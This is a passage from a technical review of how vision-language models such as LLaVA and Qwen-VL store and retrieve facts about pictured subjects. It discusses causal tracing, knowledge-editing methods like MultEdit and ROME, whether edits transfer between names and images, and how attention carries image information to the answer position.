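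Ko and colleagues tested whether the MLPs store the facts or only pass them on. They copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original, starting at the first layer and adding one layer at a time. Copying only the MLP weights produced 79% of the improvement from copying both MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights produced 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so MLPs and attention must partly duplicate each other's contribution. The gain per added MLP layer was highest in layers 8 to 15, which overlap with the layers that mattered at the image tokens.

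The experiment supports the idea that the MLPs store the fact, but the copied weights act at every position, including the question tokens and the last token, so it doesn't show that the model retrieves the fact at the image tokens. Part of the gain may also come from the wording of the answers. Ko and colleagues score all the tokens of the target answer, so if that answer is a full sentence, copying weights that make the usual phrasing more likely will raise the score even if the model gets the city wrong. The tracing experiment doesn't have this problem because it uses the same fine-tuned model in every run.

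They also compared which weights affect answers about stored facts with which affect answers about visible features, such as a person's hair colour. For each component, they squared the gradients for the two kinds of question and measured the cosine similarity between the results. The similarity was lowest in the backbone's MLPs and highest in the image encoder and projector. So the MLPs seem to contribute something to answers about stored facts beyond describing the photograph. That contribution could still be the person's identity, because a question about hair colour requires neither the identity nor the fact.

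Tracing "Who is this?" and "Where does this person live?" with the same photographs could separate identifying the person from recalling facts about them. The MLP outputs at the image tokens would be identical for both questions. Outputs that mattered equally for both would probably help to identify the person, while outputs that mattered only for the second would be better candidates for recalling the facts. The layers also need to be chosen with care, because *ViCA* found that text tokens in LLaVA-1.5 draw most heavily on the image close to layers 7 to 12. Restoring outputs there might have a large effect whatever they contain, because other tokens are about to use them.

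MLPs at the end of the prompt may also behave differently when there is an image. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, asked models about the same fact using the subject's name in text, an image, or both. They ranked MLP neurons by how strongly they directly raised the answer's score at the last token. In InstructBLIP, the top 1,000 neurons for the name and for the image overlapped by only 2.2%, and the top 50 by 1.8%.

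Fu and colleagues conclude that the model keeps knowledge for text and images in separate pathways. But when the prompt contained both the name and the image, the neurons overlapped by about 93% with those for the image alone. The presence of an image may therefore have changed which neurons were active, regardless of whether the model identified the subject from the name or the image. Images moved the top neurons towards shallower layers in InstructBLIP, while LLaVA and Qwen-VL relied mainly on deep layers for all three kinds of prompt. The scores come from the last token, where the model produces the answer, so they don't show whether MLPs at the image tokens supplied the fact.

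For facts from a LLaVA model's ordinary training, there is no good evidence of MLP lookup at the image tokens, and Venhoff and colleagues' results count against it. The evidence for lookup is stronger in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and in models that learned the facts from photographs. Even in those models, a photograph may not lead to the same stored fact as a name. The layers that mattered for faces in Ko and colleagues' LLaVA model barely overlapped with those that mattered for names, so the model may have learned a person's home city twice. If it did, editing the copy it uses for the name would not change its answer about the photograph.

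## Whether editing the located layers changes what the model says about an image

Causal tracing changes a model's internal vectors for a single run. Editing the model's weights is another way to test where a fact is stored. If one of the backbone's early MLPs stores the Space Needle's location, rewriting part of that MLP should change the model's answer when it is shown a photograph of the tower and asked "Where is this building?" If the photograph and the name lead to the same stored fact, the answer to a typed question that names the Space Needle should change too.

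Basu and colleagues tried the first of these tests on LLaVA. Their tracing had pointed to the MLPs in layers 1 to 4, at words such as "this building", so they designed MultEdit, an editing method that rewrites one of those MLPs.

### How MultEdit rewrites an MLP

MultEdit changes only the second matrix of the MLP, which Basu and colleagues treat as a memory that turns keys into values. Suppose LLaVA wrongly says that the Space Needle is in Portland. The edit works like this:

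1. Run the model on the photograph and the question, and record the vector k that enters the second matrix at "building", the last of the referring words. This is the key.
2. Treat the matrix's output at that position as a free vector z. Adjust z by gradient descent to minimise −log P("Seattle"), so that the right answer becomes likely. Call the result z*.
3. Find a new matrix W that turns k into something close to z* but stays close to the original matrix W₀.

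The last step minimises the sum of two squared errors:

‖Wk − z*‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

The first term is small when the edit works, and the second is small when the weights barely change. The constant λ, which Basu and colleagues set to 0.01, controls the balance between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution, so this step needs no further training:

W = (λW₀ + z*kᵀ)(λI + kkᵀ)⁻¹

The side effects are easier to see if we write the same solution as W₀ + (z* − W₀k)kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²). If k has length one, the output for k moves 99% of the way to z*. The output for any other input x moves in the same direction by an amount proportional to k · x, so an input with k · x = 0.1 gets about a tenth of the change and an input at right angles to k gets none.

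### What the edits achieved

Basu and colleagues applied MultEdit to about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly, most of them about well-known places, people, brands and companies. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was 0.76 when they paraphrased the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions about images fell by 1.5%. MultEdit did better than two kinds of fine-tuning on all of these measures. Editing layer 2 worked best, and edits to early layers worked better than edits to middle or late layers, which also had some success.

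These edits show that changing one early MLP can correct an answer about a photograph, but they are weaker evidence that the model stores the fact there. Basu and colleagues also used MultEdit to insert facts about rare landmarks, which vision-language models handle poorly, and the average probability of the right answer reached 0.83. LLaVA probably never learned many of these facts, in which case the edit worked just as well when layer 2 held nothing to correct.

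This isn't surprising, because the search for z* accepts any vector that leads to the right answer, even if the MLP would never produce a similar one on its own.

It is also unclear whether the edit affects only the pictured subject. The key comes from the word "building" in layer 2, after only a few attention layers. Their measurements suggest that some information from the image reaches the referring words in the first layer, so the key may differ from one photograph to another. But if it differs only slightly, an edit for the Space Needle would also make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Seattle. The 1.5% loss doesn't rule this out, because the unrelated questions came from the general-knowledge and film sets, while the edited questions came from a third set. Asking the edited question about photographs of other buildings would be a better test.

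### Does tracing show where to edit?

Research on text-only models gives a more general reason for caution. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared how much of the answer causal tracing restored at each layer with how well an edit worked there. They edited with ROME, Meng and colleagues' own method, which also rewrites the second matrix of one MLP. They scored each edit by the fraction it achieved of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. For example, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5.

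Facts with a stronger tracing effect in layer 6 were slightly harder to change by editing that layer (a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit success), whereas they should have been easier to change if tracing showed where to edit. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

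Part of the reason may be that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

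They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer can override what several others contribute. They conclude that tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where information is present during a normal run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output. Tracing does partly predict which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject's name than at other tokens.

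Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the problem gets worse when researchers optimise their edits, as MultEdit does. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter text model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, heads picked by a probe worked far better than random ones. When they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well, and nearly as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They also edited single heads, and five of the 24 they picked at random matched the full fine-tuning. This shows that an optimised edit can succeed in a place with no special role, though the result may not carry over exactly to a fact like the location of a tower, because truthfulness is a much broader property.

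Both findings weaken the argument from MultEdit. Basu and colleagues found that edits worked better on average at the traced layers than at the others, but early layers might be better for some general reason, such as having more layers after them to act on the change. Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts because the traced layers and the best layers to edit can match on average even when tracing doesn't help predict which layer suits a particular fact. The token position would be more informative here too, but MultEdit always takes its key from the referring words, so its results don't show whether an edit at the tower's image tokens would work better or worse.

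Editing later layers can also change answers about images. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) choose which layers to edit for each question from the second half of the network. They apply the logit lens at the last token, before and after each MLP, and choose the layers whose MLPs most increase the probability of the desired answer. A trained network then calculates the changes to those layers' weights. In three vision-language models, 95–97% of the edits worked.

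Gu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the layers:

| Layers edited | Edited question correct | Related questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.8% | 70.9% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 95.2% | 75.0% |
| Chosen by Gu and colleagues' method | 96.0% | 76.3% |

(They label these results as Gemma 3, but the first row is identical to their results for InternVL3.5.) The choice of layers hardly affects results on the edited question. It matters somewhat more for related questions about the same image, where editing the traced layers scores about four points higher than editing the last three. This is modest evidence that tracing can help, but the comparison includes no randomly chosen or early layers. MultEdit and this method differ in too many ways to show which half of the network is better to edit, but Hase and colleagues' explanation would predict their success in opposite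 halves.

Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied speech rather than images in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*. They gave Qwen2-Audio spoken prompts such as "Metropolitan France's capital" and added noise to the part of the recording that contained the subject. They traced large effects to the late layers of the audio encoder and to MLPs in the middle of the backbone. They then edited single layers and scored the edits out of 100, combining whether they worked, whether they survived paraphrasing, and whether they left similar facts alone. Editing the audio encoder scored 71.4, editing the backbone scored 64.1, and editing both scored 77.6.

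The success of the encoder edits suggests that research on images could benefit from looking beyond the backbone, the only part MultEdit changes. But an edit to an encoder could work by changing what the backbone receives, without changing any stored fact about France. Chung and colleagues' results also don't clearly support their conclusion that layers with larger tracing effects are better to edit. They edited only the three highest-ranked layers for each type of input and word position, and the score fell steadily from the first-ranked layer to the third in just one of the four cases. For the last word of the subject in the backbone, it rose from 56.5 for the first to 63.9 for the third. Speech is also closer to text than a photograph is, because a recording contains the subject's name, with a first and a last word.

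### Does an edit transfer between the name and the picture?

Testing whether an edit made using the subject's name also changes the model's answers about a photograph of the subject, or the reverse, can show whether the model uses the same mechanism for both. The success of the edit alone is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

Fu and colleagues report that edits made using an image and text together often fail to carry over to questions about the same fact in text alone, a problem they call "editing decoupling failure". With an editor called SERAC, LLaVA gave the new answer to 99.6% of the questions with an image but only 26.6% of those without one. However, SERAC keeps its edits in a separate memory and uses a classifier to determine when to apply them. The gap may therefore reflect only the classifier's failure to match the text questions to the edits, not how LLaVA stores facts.

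FiNE, which edits selected MLP neurons, provides a better test. Its success fell from 97.0% with an image to 92.7% without one in LLaVA, from 92.3% to 79.8% in Qwen-VL, and from 86.5% to 68.3% in InstructBLIP. Most edits still worked without the image, so the knowledge these models use with and without images can't be entirely separate. Edits made by ordinary fine-tuning transferred almost perfectly, but they also changed answers to unrelated questions so much that the transfer is little evidence of shared knowledge.

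Fu and colleagues' own method, DECODE, uses their rankings of the most influential MLP neurons for text questions and for image questions. It changes the value vectors of one group, then the other. The results after the first stage show how far an edit made using one kind of question transfers to the other.

In *MC-MKE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison using facts that their models could already recall from both a name and a photograph. To edit through the name, they paired the question with a black image. The results below are for MEND, an editor that uses a trained network to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted change to the weights.

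| Study | Model | Edit made through | Success on that kind of question | Success on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | InstructBLIP | Name | 66.5% | 55.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | InstructBLIP | Photograph | 70.6% | 50.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | InstructBLIP | Text | 88.7% | 60.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | InstructBLIP | Image | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text | 65.9% | 25.8% |
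| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image | 88.5% | 63.9% |

Transfer between text and images is usually incomplete but still considerable. In LLaVA, an edit made through text often fails when the question comes with an image, while an edit made through an image more often works in text. This fits the suggestion that a LLaVA model retrieves facts about a named subject through a pathway that a photograph doesn't fully activate. Neither study edited the MLPs that tracing locates at the last token of a name, so neither tests that pathway directly.

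The InstructBLIP results are hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' idea of separate pathways for text and images. The top neurons for the two kinds of question barely overlapped in that model, yet changing only the image neurons produced the new answer to 86.7% of the text questions. Neuron overlap evidently does not reliably predict whether an edit will transfer. DECODE does better after both stages, reaching 94.5% on text questions and 91.1% on image questions in LLaVA, but training on both kinds of question should help regardless of how the model stores its facts.

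Some of the apparent transfer may also be an artefact. In InstructBLIP, fine-tuning the last layer through the name succeeded on 99.5% of the name questions and 90.4% of the photograph questions. But Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, so the edited model may have been giving the new answer to almost anything. MEND preserved 79.3% of the unrelated answers after edits through the name and 64.8% after edits through the photograph, which makes its transfer more credible. But MEND isn't reliable across models. In MiniGPT-v2, its edits through the photograph worked only 34.2% of the time and transferred to the name 6.7% of the time.

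Transfer from text to images is even weaker when the model has to draw the image. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, used text to edit facts in models that can both read and generate images. For example, they edited a model to say that apples are blue, then asked it for a picture of an apple. Up to about 92% of the edits worked in text, but at best 18.5% of the pictures showed the new fact. Having the model write out the relevant fact before drawing raised accuracy by as much as 18.6 percentage points. The edited knowledge was therefore available to some extent, but the model usually didn't use it unless the fact was written out first. These results are only loosely comparable to those for questions about photographs, because drawing an object is a different task.

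### Changing who the model recognises

An edit can also change the name a model gives to a pictured subject without changing the stored facts. If the model then uses that name to recall a fact, its answer to a question about the subject should change too. For example, if an edit makes a model identify a photograph of Lionel Messi as Alexis Mac Allister, the model should give Mac Allister's football club when asked which team the person in the photograph plays for.

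This avoids one of the problems with the transfer results, because the correct answer to the second question differs from the answer the edit trained. Zhang and colleagues found that edits rarely carried over to the second question. Fine-tuning the last layer of InstructBLIP's language model changed the name 98.5% of the time, but the model gave the matching fact only 9.1% of the time. MEND did little better, at 88.6% and 9.5%. The models could give the facts about the new subjects when asked about them by name. When Zhang and colleagues put the new identity in the prompt instead of changing weights, InstructBLIP gave the matching fact 49.1% of the time.

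The fine-tuning result may reflect the choice of edit more than how the model works. A name that first appears in the last layer can't trigger further recall, because no layers come after it. Fine-tuning the module between the image encoder and the language model instead raised the share of matching facts to 38.1%, but ruined the model's recognition of almost everything else.

Newer models behave similarly. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL on culture-specific things such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. They picked images of things a model couldn't name and edited the model to give the right name, which worked 84–100% of the time with most methods. When shown the same image and asked a factual question, such as where people commonly play "this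 wind instrument" at weddings, the edited models answered correctly only about 8–28% of the time.

The low scores partly reflect missing knowledge. Even when the question included the name, the unedited models answered only 32–43% of factual questions correctly across the full set of concepts, so recognizing the subject couldn't have brought them near 100%. But in a sample of 422 answers from the larger Qwen3-VL model, editing corrected 35, made 21 worse and left 366 unchanged, so learning the name evidently did little to connect the image with whatever the model knew about the instrument.

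Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that the edits may come too late in the model, since most of their methods change the second half of the language model and the layers that recall facts may come earlier. Fine-tuning the projector should avoid this problem, because its output passes through every layer of the backbone, but it raised accuracy on the factual questions by only 2–5 points compared with fine-tuning the last layer. Editing early enough apparently isn't sufficient if the training only rewards the model for producing the name.

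## How the answer position gets information from the image

When a prompt names its subject, attention carries the answer from the last token of the name to the last token of the prompt. With a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Where is this building?", information about the tower could reach the last token in three ways:

- The last token attends to the tower's image tokens. This direct route is what refine-then-extract predicts.
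- A few of the last image tokens collect a summary of the whole picture, and the model reads that.
- The words of the question, such as "building", attend to the image, and the last token gets the information from them.

The causal mask allows all three.

### Blocking the direct route

Neo and colleagues tested the direct route in LLaVA-1.5 with attention knockout, using their 100 hand-picked images and open questions such as "What is on the bed?" They stopped the last token from attending to chosen image tokens, either in a block of about ten layers or in all layers. The table shows how much of the model's performance remained, where 1.00 means no loss and 0.00 means that every answer became wrong:

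| Tokens hidden from the last token | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All image tokens except the object and adjacent ones | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

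Hiding the object and its neighbours hurt performance most in layers 15 to 24. This agrees with the text-only account, in which extraction happens fairly late, and with Li and colleagues' finding that the last token's attention to the object rises around layer 15. In the earliest layers, only hiding the rest of the image mattered, which Neo and colleagues interpret as a sign that it provides context about the scene. LLaVA-Phi-3 gave similar results.

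But the model kept 67% of its performance even when the last token couldn't attend to the object or its neighbours in any layer. When Neo and colleagues instead replaced the same tokens at the input, the model kept only about 13% of its answers to these questions. So for roughly half of the questions, the model needs the information in those tokens, but the last token doesn't need to attend to them directly. The information must be able to reach the last token through other positions, which could be words in the question or other image tokens.

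### A summary in the last image tokens

Basu and colleagues had already suggested a detour through other image tokens. They calculated how much attention adds from each image token j to position i, the last of the referring words (such as "building"):

a(i, j) = Σₕ Aₕ(i, j) xⱼ Vₕ Oₕ

Here Aₕ(i, j) is the weight that head h gives to position j, xⱼ is the vector there, and the matrices Vₕ and Oₕ determine what the head copies from it. In LLaVA, the contributions were largest in the first attention layer, and they came mainly from image tokens 540 to 576, the last of the 576. Basu and colleagues hypothesise that these tokens summarise the image information relevant to the question, and leave this for future study. (Since the image tokens come before the question, any summary would have to be a general one.)

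Neo and colleagues tested the idea by stopping the last row of image tokens from attending to the other image tokens. Performance stayed at 1.00 whether they did this in any one group of layers or in all layers at once. LLaVA-1.5 therefore doesn't need to gather information in the last row to name an object.

The two results are compatible, partly because the tasks differ. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name objects, while Basu and colleagues asked for facts and general knowledge about what a photograph shows. A rough summary of a scene might be enough to recognise a famous tower but not a small object on a bed. The two studies' token ranges also differ slightly. The last row of a 24-by-24 grid is tokens 553 to 576, so tokens 540 to 552 could still have collected information during the knockout.

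A bigger problem is that the knockout may block the wrong step. In the first attention layer, "building" reads vectors that come straight from the projector, before the backbone has moved any information between image tokens. If tokens 540 to 576 already contain a summary at that point, CLIP must have produced it, and blocking attention inside the backbone would leave it intact.

There are other reasons to doubt that the last image tokens gather information from the rest of the image. CLIP has no causal mask, so there is no obvious reason for information to collect at the bottom of a picture. The last image tokens are also the closest to the question, and language models often attend more to nearby positions, so these tokens' large contributions may have little to do with what they contain. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens, which put arbitrary patches in the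 last positions, LLaVA-1.5 classified objects as well as before. A better test for facts would block attention from the token "building" to tokens 540 to 576, and compare the damage with that from blocking attention to an equally large block elsewhere in the image.

### Through the words of the question

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that most of the information from the image reaches the answer position through the question. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs, using about 920 correctly answered examples of each type. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as a 25% reduction.

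In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the question from attending to the image reduced the answer's probability by about 60% on average in layers 0 to 4. The probability dropped again near layer 10, by an average of about 21% for four of the question types. Blocking attention to patches outside the relevant objects caused most of the early drop, and blocking attention to patches showing those objects caused most of the later one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question's words first receive general information about the image and then details of the relevant objects.

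The last token seemed to get the result from the words of the question. Blocking its attention to the question, mostly in the middle layers, reduced the probability of the answer by up to about 30%. Blocking its attention to the image had almost no effect, apart from a slight drop on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" Logit lens results also fit this order. At the last token, the probability of the answer rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70% in the middle layers, and later layers then capitalised the word.

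This is strong evidence that the question's words carry visual information, but weaker evidence against the direct route. Zhang and colleagues hid the image from the last token in nine layers, so it could still attend to the image in the other 31. Half of the question types also list the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The model can then mark the right option where it appears in the question, and the last token only has to copy it. A question like "Where is this building?" has no listed options to copy from.

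In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) examined longer answers from a much larger model, InternVL2-76B. They asked it to describe 80 COCO images and then blocked attention from the image to different parts of the text. Another language model compared the objects in each new description with those in the original. It calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of original objects that remained with the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original. Two descriptions of the same image would score about 0.8 rather than 1, because the comparison is imprecise.

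When Kaduri and colleagues stopped the generated words from attending to the image at all, the score was still 0.4. The model could describe the main objects using only the image information that had passed to the words of the request, but it got details wrong, omitting a bagel and a smartphone and describing a white cap as black. When they instead stopped the words of the request from attending to the image, the score fell to zero, and the model output an apology for being unable to describe images.

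That zero is less informative than it looks, because blocking the request also blocks the direct route from the image to the position that produces the first word of the answer. Kaduri and colleagues divide the sequence into image, request and generated words, so the last token of the prompt counts as part of the request. Once the model has begun an apology, it will probably finish it, even though the later words can attend to the image.

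Kaduri and colleagues also found that the model gets information from the image mostly in the middle layers. With attention to the image allowed only in layers 20 to 40 of 80, the scores were between 0.75 and 0.81, about as high as they could be. In these layers, attention from a word for an object usually peaked on or next to that object, with a best accuracy of almost 73%. They conclude that the request holds a general description of the image, while the model gets fine details directly from the image tokens.

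One of their experiments comes closer to testing whether the model recognises individuals. They had the model process an image with the words "describe the image", then kept only the vectors at those words and asked yes/no questions about the picture. Accuracy was 70.0% on celebrities and 64.9% on landmarks, compared with 83.2% and 90.4% with the full image. Guessing would give about 50%, so the vectors preserved about 60% of the model's advantage over guessing on celebrities and 37% on landmarks. The prompt hadn't asked who the person was or which landmark was shown, so at least some information about identity seems to reach the text without a specific question.

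### The route depends on the question

Knockout can miss a route that the model normally uses if another route can replace it. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by making the routes carry different answers. Suppose the model is asked the same question about two photographs, one of a person holding a banana and one of a person holding a kite. The researchers copy the vectors at the question's words from the kite run into the banana run, in every layer. The last token can now get "banana" from the image or "kite" from the question, and the model's answer shows which source it relies on.

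They compared three tasks in Qwen3-VL-4B, using photographs and drawings of simple shapes. Recognition means naming an object, relations means saying where one object is relative to another, and localisation means saying where an object is in the picture. The first column of results shows how often the answer followed the question's words when the routes disagreed. The next two show changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after a knockout in all layers. For the last column, they replaced the image with noise but kept the words' vectors from the original run.

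| Task | Answer follows the words | Image hidden from the last token | Image hidden from the question | Accuracy from the words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Recognition, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9% |
| Relations, shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100.0% |
| Relations, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9% |
| Localisation, shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
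| Localisation, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8% |

For recognition, the model normally relies on the direct route, as Neo and colleagues proposed. In a test using their photographs and questions, the answer followed the image in 96.7% of 61 pairs. For relations, the model relies on the question's words. For localisation, it uses the direct route when the image is a single shape on a white background, but relies on the question's words when the image is a photograph. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene the model may have to find the object before it can give the object's location.

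The question's format also mattered. Copying the question's words began to change the answer when the recognition prompt listed the possible answers, but not when the question was merely paraphrased. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues, whose questions often listed options or asked about positions and comparisons, reached a different conclusion from Neo and colleagues.

The knockout results show how easily the model can switch. Hiding the whole image from the last token did no harm to recognition, even though the model normally uses that route. The question's words contain enough information to take over. They do so less well when they are the only source, at 81.9% for photographs, although without any image the model scored only 9.6%. (These accuracies are somewhat generous, because Salazar and colleagues compared only the valid answers. With shapes, the noise image made the model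 say "center" almost every time in the localisation task, but the correct direction still ranked above the other three.)

In the experiment, the answer followed the image when the image and the words conflicted, which shows that the image contributes more. The words may still contribute when the two agree, with both raising the score of "banana", much as several paths add up in Chughtai and colleagues' account of factual recall from text. LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 gave similar results for the main findings.

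None of these tasks needs a stored fact about an individual, so they don't show which route "Where is this building?" would take. Basu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the information goes through the question's words. Attention contributions from the last referring word to the last token were largest in layers 16 and 17 of LLaVA, and they were larger when the model answered correctly. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the model's own confidence. This evidence is only correlational, and the same two layers could also be passing on which kind of subject the question is about.

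The route affects where the model could retrieve the fact. If the tower's identity moves to "building" before retrieval, that word could serve the same function as the last token of a name, and the MLPs there could supply "Seattle". An experiment that tests only the image tokens for facts would not detect this.

### The heads that read the image

A small fraction of attention heads is especially important for getting information from the image. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that models use to locate an object when drawing a box around it. They scored each head by the share of its attention that goes to image tokens inside the correct box while the model writes the coordinates, averaged over the output tokens and the examples. Disabling the 20 highest-scoring heads, 1.7–2.6% of the total, lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points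 across eleven models, while disabling 20 random heads had little effect. Without the high-scoring heads, the models still wrote coordinates in the right format, but the boxes were in the wrong places.

The same heads also mattered for questions about attributes, spatial relations, counting and visual mathematics. Heads that Park and colleagues found in one vision-language model remained important in others with the same backbone, even when the encoder and projector were different. This suggests that much of the ability to read an image comes from the language model. But disabling the heads that retrieve passages from long texts did much less damage to the boxes, so the backbone doesn't simply use the same few heads to retrieve text and read images.

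An 80-point loss seems to conflict with Salazar and colleagues' finding that the last token can do without the image. The task probably explains part of the difference. Words in the question may be able to hold "left" or "banana", but a box requires precise coordinates, the sort of detail that Kaduri and colleagues found models read directly from the image. Disabling a head can also affect more than blocking one route would, because the same head may carry information from the image to the question.

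A model can also attend to the right place and still answer incorrectly. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), four models answered yes/no questions about one image in a set of ten. A single attention head picked out the relevant image 79–84% of the time, but the models answered only 66–68% of the questions correctly. Guessing on a yes/no question is right about half the time, so the models must often have failed to use the relevant image even when the head picked it out.

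### When the image contradicts stored knowledge

Sometimes the last token has access to both a visible answer and a remembered one. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* with 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked five models either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour that kind of object usually is. The models were good at reporting the colour in the picture, but when asked about the usual colour, they were right only 18–56% of the time, compared with over 90% when the picture showed the object in its usual colour.

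To find the components responsible, Lietzow and colleagues used pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. They swapped the last-token output of one attention head at a time between the runs with the two questions. Only 2.5–4.8% of heads had a clear effect, most of them in the second half of the network. Swapping the outputs of some of these heads, which they call promoting heads, moved the answer towards the one from the other run. Setting all the promoting heads' outputs to zero changed 68–96% of the answers about usual colours to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the picture.

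Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models report what is in the image by default, and that a small set of heads has to override this with stored knowledge. A few late heads write the colour word into the last token's vector. Most of the others seem to control whether the information comes from the image or from stored knowledge. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, these heads put about 20 percentage points less of their attention on the image when the question asked about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, their attention to the image hardly changed, although the heads were just as important.

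MLPs at the last token generally mattered less. Removing the influential ones changed 74% of the stored-knowledge answers in the smallest Qwen model but only 11–29% in the other four. Lietzow and colleagues suggest that the MLPs amplify stored knowledge once the heads have selected it.

The result extends beyond colours. With pictures such as a snowplow clearing sand, the same procedure found nearly all of the same promoting heads. Disabling them changed 38–59% of the answers from stored knowledge and 4–14% of the answers about the picture. However, each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

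The size of the asymmetry may partly come from how Lietzow and colleagues chose the heads. The two runs used the same picture and differed only in the question, so the method favours heads that respond to the word "usually". Disabling those heads might leave the model's stored knowledge that strawberries are red intact but remove information about what the question asked. When they compared two pictures with the same question instead, disabling the heads they found changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the picture. That is still below the 68–96% for stored knowledge, but the gap is smaller.

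These experiments also provide little evidence about how a model recalls a fact from an image, because the question names the strawberry. A model can retrieve "red" from the word, as a text-only model would. The heads help it choose between the colour it recalled from the word and the colour in the image. A photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Where is this building?" involves no such choice, and only the picture identifies the subject.

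### Does changing the last token have any effect?

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, April 2026) reports that interventions on the last token, a standard tool for text-only models, "do not affect" vision-language models. If correct, this would undermine much of the work discussed here.

In another experiment on the same collection of recoloured objects, the researchers swapped the picture instead of the question. For example, they ran a model on a blue banana and on a yellow one, copied vectors at a single layer from the yellow run into the blue run, and checked whether the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". Copying only the last token's vector changed the answer this way in 0–1% of cases, while copying the vectors at every position did so in 60–84% across nine models. Copying only the vectors at the question's words changed at most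 2% of answers, but copying only those at the image tokens usually worked almost as well as copying all of them.

The intervention at the last token probably failed more because of its timing than because visual information is spread over many image tokens, which is the explanation Nooralahzadeh and colleagues give. They tried only one layer per model, such as layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. In their logit lens results, the visible colour overtakes the usual one at the last token slightly later, at around layer 13.5 in LLaVA-1.5 and 19.8 in Qwen2-VL. If an experimenter inserts the yellow banana's vector before that point, the later layers can still get "blue" from the image tokens. Copying the last token's vector after the final layer would have to change the answer.

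Experiments that cover all the layers support this explanation. Lietzow and colleagues changed answers by swapping the last token's vector. Most of the effect built up over a range of layers that began 52–76% of the way through the network. The comparison with Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' work is imperfect because Lietzow and colleagues varied the question instead of the image. But Salazar and colleagues did vary the image, and the last token also became the main influence on the answer in the later layers.

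The same failure occurs in text-only models, so it doesn't distinguish vision-language models from them either. In the study by Meng and colleagues, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues cite for the standard method, restoring a vector at the last token of the prompt also had a large effect only in the late layers.

Their other results are more useful, and show that the colour was still mainly in the image tokens, not in the question's words, at the layers they tested. This fits the direct route, although the colour could have reached the words later. Qwen2-VL was a partial exception. Copying the image tokens changed 57 of 100 answers and copying everything changed 82, but copying the question's words alone changed none. Some information about the colour had apparently left the image tokens by then, but not enough to determine the answer by itself.

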